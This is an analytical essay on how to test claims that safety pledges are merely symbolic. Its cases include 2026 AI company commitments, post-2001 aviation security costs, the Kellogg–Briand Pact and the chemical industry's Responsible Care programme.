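# Dismissing safety and restraint proposals as symbolic, and how to test the charge

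## What the charge of symbolism claims

When governments, companies or campaigners propose ways to make a technology safer, or to hold back from building or using it, critics often call the proposal symbolic. They expect people to sign it, applaud it and carry on as before. Critics have made this objection to peace treaties and industrial safety codes for a century, and it is now a common reply to pledges about artificial intelligence (AI). The objection is sometimes correct, but it is vague, and two people who dismiss the same pledge as symbolic can mean different things.

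On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories endorsed four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collected responses. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, found the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies could define safety for themselves and faced no stated consequence for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, pointed out that it leaves key terms such as "alignment" undefined. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing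 critic of generative AI, paraphrased it as an agreement not to be regulated, followed by "Trust us". He also noted that it contains nothing about slowing down, which some of the same executives had called for two weeks earlier.

These critics were making different claims. "It's only symbolic" can mean that the step is too small to matter (trivial), that the people taking it mainly want to be seen doing so (performative), that nothing makes anyone comply (unenforceable), or that it replaces something better (decoy). A pledge can be sincere but trivial, or cynical but well enforced, in which case the cynicism may not matter much.

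Strictly, a commitment is symbolic if conduct and outcomes are the same as they would have been without it, and effective if it changes conduct and thereby changes outcomes. Only critics who call a commitment trivial come close to claiming directly that it is symbolic in this sense. Bad motives and missing enforcement are reasons to expect that a commitment will be symbolic. A decoy is worse than symbolic, because the world would have been better off without it.

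### Size, enforcement and displacement

Whether a delay seems trivial depends on what it is compared with. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, called the delay slight compared with the four months for which Anthropic had earlier held back a finished model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it with the gap between competitors. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both comparisons are fair, but neither settles whether the delay is trivial as a safety measure. That depends on how much security and alignment work the company can finish in the time, and on whether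 the work makes the model safer.

A small effect alone is a poor reason to reject a proposal, because a small benefit is still worth having if it outweighs the drawbacks. Defenders of modest proposals sometimes accuse their critics of optimisation bias, a habit of rejecting any step that is not the best, the largest or the most measurable one. Smallness does count against a proposal in two situations. The first is when the proposal uses up something scarce, such as money or a legislature's time, that would do more good elsewhere. The second is when the problem has a threshold, so that one step achieves almost nothing until others are taken too. For example, a lock on one of five doors keeps nobody out if the other four have no locks.

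Enforcement is easier to define. It requires a standard precise enough to break, someone outside who can see the breach, and a consequence. Jarovsky's complaint about the accord concerns the standard, and Weatherall's mainly concerns the consequence. Tech Trenches attacked Anthropic's delay over visibility, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The phrase "lacks teeth" can hide which of the three is missing. In November 2026 ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration sponsored by President Macron of France, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA thought it toothless. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk. Penalties alone would not fix that, because companies would have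 no definite limit to exceed.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies an existing test from American law to the pact. Its author is a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Any agreement the committee makes with a company to reduce such a risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article argues that the pact is not enforceable and leaves the participating companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

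A promise that nobody can enforce is less likely to be kept, but it may still be kept. Companies keep some unenforceable promises out of habit, out of concern for their reputation, or because their own staff take the words seriously. Loose terms can also be useful while nobody yet knows what the right test is. HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* reports that supporters of the accord praised it for keeping safeguards adaptable. If the promise takes little effort and displaces nothing, a low chance of compliance is better than none, and the sensible response to the criticism is to add an inspector. The promise is no longer worth having if other people become less careful because of it.

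That last possibility is the decoy claim, and people who make it usually offer too little evidence. They need to show that a better measure has a real prospect of adoption and that the weaker measure reduces that prospect. Marcus's paraphrase of the accord, that the companies sign in order to escape regulation, amounts to a decoy claim. The accord's text offers little support for his reading, since it leaves open that its steps might later become law, and a voluntary scheme can be a trial run for a statute as well as a substitute for one.

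Sometimes, though, a measure's own text blocks stronger ones. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. By his account, it would bar American states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and so would undo most of the leading AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. A critic of such a bill can point to the clause that restricts the states. Without such a clause, the critic needs evidence of crowding out, meaning that a weak measure lowers the chance of a stronger one through politics or complacency. Where that evidence is good, this charge counts more directly against adoption than the other three. Even then, one has to weigh what the weak measure would deliver against the lost chance of the strong one.

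### Motive

A factory owner might fit guards to his machines only because a newspaper is sending a photographer, but the guards would still keep fingers out of the gears. Someone who concluded from his motive that the guards were useless would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim or proposal by its origin instead of its merits.

The example works because the guards, once fitted, stay fitted. Many safety commitments are promises about later conduct, and whether the owner will maintain the guards after the photographer has gone depends a good deal on why he put them up. Here motive is evidence, and a little arithmetic (with invented figures) shows how strong. Say that a sincere company would keep a certain costly promise nine times in ten, and an insincere one three times in ten. Observers who think the company as likely sincere as not should expect it to keep the promise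 with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

If they then learn something discreditable about the company and cut the chance that it is sincere to one fifth, the estimated chance of compliance falls to 0.42. If a competent inspector and a heavy fine lead sincere companies to comply 95% of the time and insincere ones 90%, the same discovery lowers the estimate only from 0.925 to 0.91. Suspicion about motive matters most where enforcement is missing, which is why critics so often allege insincerity and missing enforcement together, and why it helps to consider the two charges separately.

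Motives are hard to observe, so the best evidence about them tends to be conduct, including costly signals, which are acts whose burden a sincere party is more willing to accept than an insincere one. Conduct can also count against a company. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the critics pointed to the company's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk. The revision removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. The accusation is about motive, but it rests mostly on the company's record. Withdrawing one promise gives people a reason to doubt the next, whether the company acted out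 of greed or after honest reflection.

The word "performative" also causes confusion. Critics of safety pledges use it to suggest that a pledge binds nobody, but the philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), used it for an utterance that does what it says. A person who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has thereby promised and is obliged to keep the promise. Austin was explicit that this holds even when the speaker is insincere, though he considered insincerity an abuse of the procedure.

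In Austin's sense, the White House accord also has a weakness that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. As Homeland Security News Wire points out, the signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place, and they used "will" only for an undertaking to meet regularly on standards. Believing that companies should do something is not a promise to do it, so on this reading the undertaking to meet is the accord's only promise.

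### The futility thesis

Critics can also predict failure without examining a particular pledge. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of argument against reform into three patterns. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The jeopardy thesis is that it will do too much harm by endangering some earlier achievement. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing, because the causes of the problem lie too deep for the reform to reach. His examples of the futility thesis include Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, Italian social theorists who argued around 1900 that universal suffrage would leave a small elite in charge much as before.

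Hirschman distrusted all three patterns. According to The New York Review of Books, he showed them to be "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". "Mechanical" matters most for the charge of symbolism, because if the same argument can be made against the vote, the welfare state and a treaty, the fact that it can also be made against a new proposal is no evidence about that proposal. Hirschman also complained that people who proclaim futility tend to do so early, leaving no room for the learning and correction that can turn a weak first version into a working one. He criticized reformers too, because they have stock arguments of their own, and he thought that both sets obstruct democratic argument. He advised everyone to weigh the risks of acting and of failing to act.

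Some measures, however, are futile. Past claims of futility may have been wrong, but that does not show that a present one is, and rejecting it because reactionaries have always made such claims commits the genetic fallacy. Serious claims of futility are more specific than reflexive ones. "Pledges never change anything" is too general to test against one pledge, but a defender could investigate the claim that "this pledge will fail because the companies that signed it have given no employee the power to stop a release."

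### From words to outcomes

A critic who makes a specific charge of symbolism identifies where the pledge will break down. There are only a few possible places, because a commitment has to pass from words to internal policy, then to practice, and then to outcome. Suppose a company promises outside testing of its AI models. The words are the public promise. Internal policy is the rule that gives testers access before a release and requires a named person to act on what they find. Practice is whether testers get the model in time in the week before a launch. The outcome is the number and severity of the accidents that follow. Each stage needs its own evidence, because evidence about an early stage, such as a signature or a published policy, is weak evidence about a later one.

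Every stage is judged against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the commitment. If a company keeps its promise fully but would have done the same testing anyway, the commitment is symbolic even though the company's practice is excellent. Comparing companies that signed with companies that refused can mislead because of selection effects, which are differences between the two groups that existed before anyone signed.

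Losses along the chain multiply. For example, ten companies of equal size might sign a pledge. Six write it into their internal policy, three of those six follow the policy, and following it prevents a fifth of a company's accidents. Accidents across the ten then fall by 6%. If one of the three would have behaved identically anyway, the pledge itself prevented only 4%. A critic who calls the pledge symbolic is right that this result is disappointing, but a 4% reduction still matters if the accidents are bad enough.

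Sociologists call a break in the later part of the chain decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, clients and peers expect them, and an organisation without them looks negligent. When an expected structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep the structure but let the work diverge from it, without necessarily intending to deceive anyone. The policy satisfies outsiders, staff carry on as before, and everyone avoids inspecting too closely.

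In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow the policy faithfully, sometimes at great expense, but the outcome does not improve. They thought the second gap was becoming more common because demands for accountability push organisations to carry out policies whose results are hard to measure. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own rules will catch a company that ignores them but pass one whose rules do no good.

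Critics of AI companies use the word "safetywashing" for both failures. It means presenting activity as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' term for exaggerated claims of environmental benefit, and an early use for AI is Adam Scholl's post *Safetywashing* on the forum LessWrong in July 2022. Richard Ren and colleagues later offered a way to measure the problem in a 2024 paper of the same name. They compared AI models' scores on safety benchmarks with the same models' general capability and found that on many of the benchmarks the two rose together. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and report its higher benchmark score as progress on safety. Even if the company runs the test honestly, the score is weak evidence that the model is safer, which is a gap between means and ends.

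In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) make a stronger accusation against chatbots with humanlike personalities. They suggest that measures that give a chatbot a better-behaved personality may deepen the emotional attachment through which it harms people, while the company passes responsibility to the user. This is Hirschman's perversity thesis rather than a charge of symbolism. To establish it, one would have to show that users fare worse with the measures than without them, not only that the measures do not help.

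### Security theatre

The "theater" in that title comes from "security theater", a phrase the security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by his account with unloaded guns. Arguments about symbolism rarely put figures on the effect, but there has been an attempt to do so for aviation.

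Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), examined two defences against a repetition of those attacks: hardened cockpit doors, and the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights. For each they calculated

cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (deaths per year without the new measures × share of the risk removed).

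Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the new security, an attack on the scale of 2001 would occur every ten years, an average of about 300 deaths a year. They estimated that screening, intelligence and other work before boarding removes half of that risk. They divided the other half equally between three defences on board: the doors, the marshals, and crew and passengers who now know that they have to fight back. Each defence therefore accounts for 16.67%, but marshals can only help on flights they are on. Although some press estimates put their coverage at 5% of flights or less, Stewart and Mueller allowed a 10% chance that one would be aboard a hijacked aircraft, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67%.

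The doors cost about $40 million a year and save an expected 50 lives, or $800,000 per life. The marshals cost about $900 million, including the airlines' lost seats, and save an expected five, or $180 million per life. American regulators usually treat $1 million to $10 million per life as the limit of reasonable spending. Stewart and Mueller varied the shares of risk because they were judgements.

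| Assumption | Cockpit doors, cost per life saved | Air marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $0.8 million | $180 million |
| Measures before boarding remove 80% of the risk | $2 million | $450 million |
| Measures before boarding remove none of it | $0.4 million | $90 million |
| Crew and passengers do not resist | $0.53 million | $120 million |

The doors cost less than $10 million per life saved as long as they remove at least 1.33% of the risk. Marshals on one flight in ten would cost $30 million per life saved, even if no other defence worked.

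The assumption about frequency is less certain than any of these. Stewart and Mueller concede that one could treat 2001 as a freak event and put the expected deaths near zero, in which case neither measure would be worth its price. But the ranking of the two measures does not depend on this assumption. With a tenth of the assumed deaths, the doors would cost $8 million per life and still pass, while the marshals would need eighteen times the assumed deaths to come down to $10 million. The most serious gap is deterrence, since a hijacker who cannot tell which flights carry a marshal might avoid all of them. Stewart and Mueller reply that someone would have to demonstrate such an effect, and that none of the 59 arrests marshals had made since 2001 concerned terrorism.

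On these figures the marshals save five people a year, so they are not symbolic in the strict sense. The objection is that the money could do more elsewhere. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that smoke alarms save a life for about $200,000. They also raise a smaller worry that marshals may act as a decoy, because passengers who believe one is on board may hesitate to tackle a hijacker themselves.

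How conspicuous a measure is does not determine whether it is merely symbolic. Schneier counted only two changes after 2001 as effective: the cockpit doors, which few passengers notice, and passengers' readiness to fight back, which costs nothing and is invisible until it is needed. In a later study, Stewart and Mueller found that air marshals, who travel in plain clothes, and behaviour detection officers fail a cost-benefit test, at a combined cost of nearly $1.3 billion a year. The measures that passed included the Visible Intermodal Protection Response teams, whose patrols may deter attackers precisely because they can be seen.

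## The 1928 treaty renouncing war

Fifteen governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928. The pact, formally the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War*, is usually named after the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand. In Article I, the parties condemned war as a way of settling international controversies and renounced it "as an instrument of national policy in their relations with one another". In Article II, they agreed to settle every dispute by "pacific means". Sixty-three nations eventually joined.

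The treaty set up no court and prescribed no penalty. The closest it came to one was a line in the preamble under which a signatory that resorted to war should lose the treaty's benefits. The treaty also did not define self-defence. Kellogg had told the other governments that each kept the right to defend itself and could decide alone when circumstances required it.

### Ridicule and apparent refutation

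The American Senate approved the Pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929, then turned to a bill for fifteen new cruisers. Carter Glass of Virginia voted for the treaty but dismissed it as trivial, saying he was not simple enough to think it worth a postage stamp as a means to permanent peace. James Reed of Missouri called it an "international kiss", which is closer to calling it performative. Later critics have more often called it unenforceable. World History Commons, a teaching site, lists the lack of enforcement methods as one reason many people see the Pact as largely ineffective.

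Critics could also call the Pact a decoy, but no stronger treaty was close to adoption for it to displace. In *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book about the Pact, the historian Daniel Gorman notes that Senator William Borah supported outlawing war although he had opposed the League of Nations, whose members took on real obligations to resist aggression. However, the Senate had already rejected the League, and the Geneva Protocol, a European plan to back compulsory arbitration with sanctions, had collapsed in 1925.

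Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Japan began a full-scale war against China in 1937, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Of the fifteen original parties, only Ireland stayed out of the Second World War. The senators who had joked about the treaty now seemed to have predicted its failure.

### From the Pact to the UN Charter

Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Pact worked by changing what a war could legally achieve. Before 1928, a state could lawfully go to war over a grievance and keep any land it conquered, however flimsy the grievance. Treaties signed at gunpoint were valid. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not legally impose economic sanctions on the aggressor. These rules all assumed that war was lawful, so once governments had renounced war, their lawyers had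 to find new rules.

In 1932, after Japan seized Manchuria, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by violating the Pact. The League of Nations soon adopted the same policy, which became known as the Stimson doctrine. It did not get Japan out of Manchuria. But Hathaway and Shapiro claim that it made conquered land less valuable to hold, because a conqueror whose title nobody accepts has trouble selling the land's resources or even getting mail in and out. Since states had mostly fought for land, they argue, fewer wars would be worth starting.

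The rules on neutrality changed next. In 1940 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht advised the American attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the Pact had destroyed the legal basis for strict impartiality. Jackson used the argument in 1941 to defend Lend-Lease, under which the United States supplied the Allies while still formally at peace. Britain and the United States also renounced territorial gains that year, in the Atlantic Charter.

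After the war, prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Nazi leaders with crimes against peace, meaning the planning and waging of aggressive war. The Pact had created no such crime, but the judges reasoned that a war fought in breach of it was illegal and that those who planned an illegal war were criminals. *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2025) recounts that the United Nations Charter of 1945 went further than the Pact. Article 2(4) forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, whether or not anyone calls it a war. The Charter also made a Security Council responsible for enforcement.

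The evidence for these links is uneven. Stimson and Robert Jackson both named the Pact as their reason. For the Charter, Hathaway and Shapiro rely partly on James Shotwell, a campaigner for the Pact who wrote an early draft of the Charter in 1942. Another reviewer, the historian Stephen Wertheim, answers that Shotwell had always preferred enforceable sanctions, and that the American planners drew more on the League, the British Empire and the Allied councils of the First World War. On that account, the drafters took the Charter's means of enforcement from a tradition that the Pact's more pacifist supporters had rejected.

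### Conquest before and after

Hathaway and Shapiro also wanted to know whether states behaved differently. They compiled every exchange of territory between states from 1816 to 2014, more than 800 entries, and picked out those that involved armed conflict or some lesser use of force. Their reply to the reviewers gives these averages:

| Period | Conquests per year | Territory conquered per year |
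|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 km² |
| 1929–1948 | slightly fewer | slightly less |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 km² |

*Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a Gulf News article, gives the risk to a single country. Before the 1928 pact, the average state had a 1.33% chance of suffering a conquest in any year, or about one every 75 years. Since the Second World War, the chance has been 0.17%, or about one every 590 years.

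The fall in conquest came twenty years after the Pact, too late for the Pact to be a simple explanation. Hathaway and Shapiro accept this. The New York Times' *When the Governments of the World Agreed to Banish War* (2018) quotes their conclusion that conquest fell decisively only from 1948, because of the new international institutions and "perhaps" nuclear weapons. Their evidence that the Pact itself mattered is that, after the Second World War, the victors reversed nearly all the conquests made since 1928, including ones made well before 1939. China got Manchuria back and Ethiopia regained its independence. The Soviet Union was the only Ally to gain much territory.

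These reversals suggest that the treaty mattered, but the Allies also stripped Japan of Taiwan and Korea, which it had acquired before 1928, in 1895 and 1910. Most of the conquests the Allies reversed had been made by the losing side, and any victors might have undone them even without the treaty.

*Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, a critical essay, points out that the area conquered per decade was already declining after the 1890s. Averaging over 1816–1928 hides that decline and makes the later drop look more sudden. Brazeal notes in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* that governments had begun restricting war by law before the Pact, for example by banning wars to collect debts in 1907.

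### Whether it would have happened anyway

John Mueller, a political scientist and the third reviewer, thinks history would have turned out much the same without the Pact. In his view, the First World War turned opinion in developed countries against war, and League members had agreed not to change borders by force a decade before the Pact. He sees the Pact as writing down a norm that already existed, which is the charge of symbolism in its strict sense.

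Hathaway and Shapiro reply that a cause need not be indispensable. If two separate fires burn down a house, each is a cause, although the house would have burned down without it. That is a fair point about the word "cause", but it does not answer Mueller, because a fire makes no difference to a house that would have burned down anyway. They also compare the Pact to Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented sooner or later. On this comparison, the Pact gets credit for making the change come earlier. That could be worth a great deal, but it is a smaller claim than the one in their subtitle, that the plan to outlaw war "remade the world".

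Their argument is stronger when applied to a single decision, Stimson's refusal in 1932 to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria. States had recognised one another's conquests for centuries, so it is hard to see why he would have refused without the Pact. He cited it himself, and because the United States had never joined the League, he could not appeal to an American obligation under the League's Covenant. But in 1915 an earlier secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, had already told Japan that the United States would not recognise any agreement that impaired China's territorial integrity. Nothing came of Bryan's refusal, whereas the League adopted Stimson's, so the Pact probably helped the policy spread even if it did not supply the idea.

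Conquest declined only after 1945, and other explanations point to changes in that period. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers suicidal, American power protected allies and punished invaders, and trade made it cheaper to buy resources than to seize them. In Soldatenko, Hathaway and Patja's *Oona Hathaway on the Collapse of Norms Against the Use of Force* (2025), a podcast interview, Hathaway agrees that power, nuclear weapons and trade matter but argues that law shaped how states used them. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not use them to take Canada or Greenland. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector have also largely stopped conquering one another.

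That last observation suggests that nuclear weapons are not the whole explanation. Her argument that countries trade freely only when they don't fear invasion is harder to assess, because trade may also make invasion less attractive. As for American power, Hathaway and Shapiro themselves write that the system depends on the United States continuing to play a central role. A critical review in Lawfare cites the Concert of Europe, the balance-of-power arrangement that followed the Congress of Vienna in 1815, as an earlier peace among European states that did not depend on outlawing war.

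### Small seizures since 1945

Hathaway and Shapiro counted territory that changed hands, while the political scientist Dan Altman counted attempts to take it. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that the decline was narrower than earlier scholars had thought. Attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to seize parts of states had not. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and hoped that the victim would not fight for it, a tactic known as the fait accompli.

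*The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) reports some of Altman's figures. An earlier study had found that only 27% of territorial conflicts in 1951–2000 ended with land changing hands, compared with 67% to 90% in previous half-centuries. Altman used consistent coding and put the 1951–2000 figure at 59%. Before 1980, 28% of attempts to seize territory targeted unpopulated land and 31% targeted undefended land. After 1980, both shares were 60%. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes his new book, which covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and again finds that large conquests dwindled while small seizures persisted.

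This is a problem for the mechanism in *The Internationalists*. If non-recognition deters conquest by making land less valuable to the conqueror, it should deter small seizures too. Altman concludes that states are avoiding acts likely to start a war but are still willing to take land. He calls the change in conquest "a symptom of war's decline, not its cause", which reverses the cause and effect in Hathaway and Shapiro's account.

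Later work by Altman offers them a possible answer. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land explains few of these seizures. Those responsible often want to be seen taking it, and military officers may be pursuing their careers. Non-recognition would do little to discourage such officers, even if it discourages governments that want the land.

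Even with Altman's corrections, large conquests have declined. According to The Economist, his data show violent bids for territory falling from roughly one a year to almost none, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas. But he has weakened the explanation for this decline. His version is in one respect closer to the Pact's wording, since the parties renounced war and, as Wertheim points out, never mentioned conquest.

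### Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and claimed four more regions that autumn. Hathaway and Shapiro had called Crimea the exception that proves the rule, because states conquered the equivalent of eleven Crimeas a year before 1928. The larger war is harder to treat as an exception. Hathaway replies in the interview that murders do not make laws against murder pointless. She is right that one violation does not refute a law, but the comparison cannot show how many violations the law prevents.

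The average rate of conquest is also a slow test of whether the rule is collapsing. By 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, roughly 115,000 square kilometres. If it kept all of that and nobody else conquered anything, the average for 1949–2026 would be about 14,000 square kilometres a year, slightly below the figure in the table. Whether other governments recognise a conquest is a quicker test. Russia held nominal referendums to justify its annexations, and very few governments have recognised the annexations. Hathaway and Patrick warned in August 2025 that a settlement might effectively cede much of the occupied land, and that the ban on force could prove to be the "paper tiger" sceptics had always called it.

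### Setting a deadline

In 1939 it was reasonable to call the Pact a failure. Hathaway and Shapiro say it had only begun a process that would take two decades and a world war. New law often works slowly, because officials and courts need a rule before they can build on it. But a defender who sets no deadline can credit the Pact with every later peace and dismiss every later war as a sign that the process is unfinished. The futility thesis, which holds that the causes of war lie too deep for a treaty to reach, is also impossible to refute if its supporters can wait indefinitely for the next invasion.

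To make the claim testable, a defender has to say beforehand what should happen and by when. Past rates of conquest suggest how long to wait. The rate before 1928 implies about twelve conquests in a decade, and the rate since 1948 implies between two and three. The defender could agree to admit failure if there are more than five in a decade. If conquests occurred independently of one another, the old rate would produce five or fewer in only about 2% of decades, and the new rate would do so in about 95%. But conquests cluster in large wars, so twenty years would be a safer period. The Pact alone fails this test, because conquest had declined only slightly by 1948. The defender can still claim that the Pact helped to produce the Charter.

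That claim needs evidence from the years in between. Pezeshk, then a doctoral student, responded to Hathaway and Shapiro's newspaper article by asking for evidence that policymakers had changed how they argued about legitimate reasons for war, and that those who later built the rule against conquest into institutions had referred to the Pact. A harder test is whether governments refuse to recognise a conquest even when refusing harms their own interests. Professions of peace are much weaker evidence because, as Mueller notes, Hitler made them in every foreign policy speech of the 1930s.

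By these signs, the Pact did well in 1932, when the League adopted non-recognition. It did badly in 1938, when Britain and France recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in the hope of keeping Mussolini away from Hitler, and an observer that year should have concluded that the Pact was failing. The observer should have begun to reconsider by 1941, when the American attorney general was citing it to justify arming one side in a war.

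## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry adopted in October 1989, is easier to assess than the 1928 pact. Nearly every country joined the pact, so there was no comparable group of outsiders to show how states would have behaved without it. About 130 companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and more than a thousand did not, and federal law required larger plants in both groups to report the toxic chemicals they released.

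The industry acted because of the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt the reputation of other chemical companies. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careless company could therefore bring regulation on the whole industry, so careful companies had a reason to raise everyone's standards. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that they emerged in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

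According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, Responsible Care was introduced in the mid-1980s, and the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted a version of it by 2000.

### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and customers' safe use of products.

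The codes prescribed activities, not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but left the amount to each company. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress in a report that the chief executive signed and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the problem was legal, since antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

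Critics called the programme public relations. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite Michael Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the association to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Givel's argument combines two charges, that the programme was performative and that it was a decoy. The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critic's web page, calls the industry's commitment "tepid" and points out that the industry abolished the programme's Public Advisory Panel in 2000.

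The association said openly that it aimed to improve public perception by improving its members' performance. Basta, who defended the programme in the trade press, was willing to suppose that it began as a move to head off regulation, but thought its later development remarkable.

### Slower improvement among members

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of chemical releases. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

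Companies that took part in 1990 were more likely than others to be dirtier than predicted. Over the next six years, they also improved more slowly relative to their branches of the industry. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself in other years to remove lasting differences between companies. The estimate was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, and only those that did could reveal an effect in this comparison.

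Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite these results as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive. King and Lenox themselves were fairly confident that members had not improved faster than non-members, but warned against asserting that the programme had slowed members down. They also suggested that members might have reported their emissions more scrupulously and so looked dirtier than they were.

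King and Lenox found that after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-member companies but by only about 2 at member companies. Counted plant by plant, the gap was narrower, about 13 points against 6. They suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out. If so, the programme reduced pollution, but comparing the two groups would make it look like a failure. The faster improvement may have had other causes, though. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's long-run progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

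### Estimating what would have happened

The underlying difficulty is that members differed from non-members before they joined. An invented example shows how much this can matter. It gives average emissions per plant in tonnes a year, and the last column is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe for members.

| Plants | Before the programme | After | After, had there been no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
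| Members | 200 | 150 | 170 |
| Non-members | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The programme cut members' emissions to 150 tonnes, 20 tonnes less than they would have emitted without it. A researcher who looked only at the "after" column would see members emitting 70 tonnes more than non-members and might conclude that the programme was harmful. An industry spokesman who looked only at members would credit the programme with their entire 50-tonne fall.

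A better method, which economists call difference in differences, is to compare the changes in the two groups. Non-members' emissions fell by 20%. If members' emissions would also have fallen by 20% without the programme, they would have reached 160 tonnes, so the programme appears to have saved 10 tonnes. This estimate correctly shows a saving but is half the true figure, because members' plants were harder to clean up and would have improved by only 15% without help. If the researcher assumes instead that both groups would have improved by the same number of tonnes, the estimate is 30, which is too high. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme, and the researcher has to decide whether the same trend means the same percentage or the same number of tonnes.

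Instrumental variables are a way round this problem. The researcher looks for something that makes companies more likely to join the programme but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too. The New Jersey rules give Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is evidence about the programme's effect.

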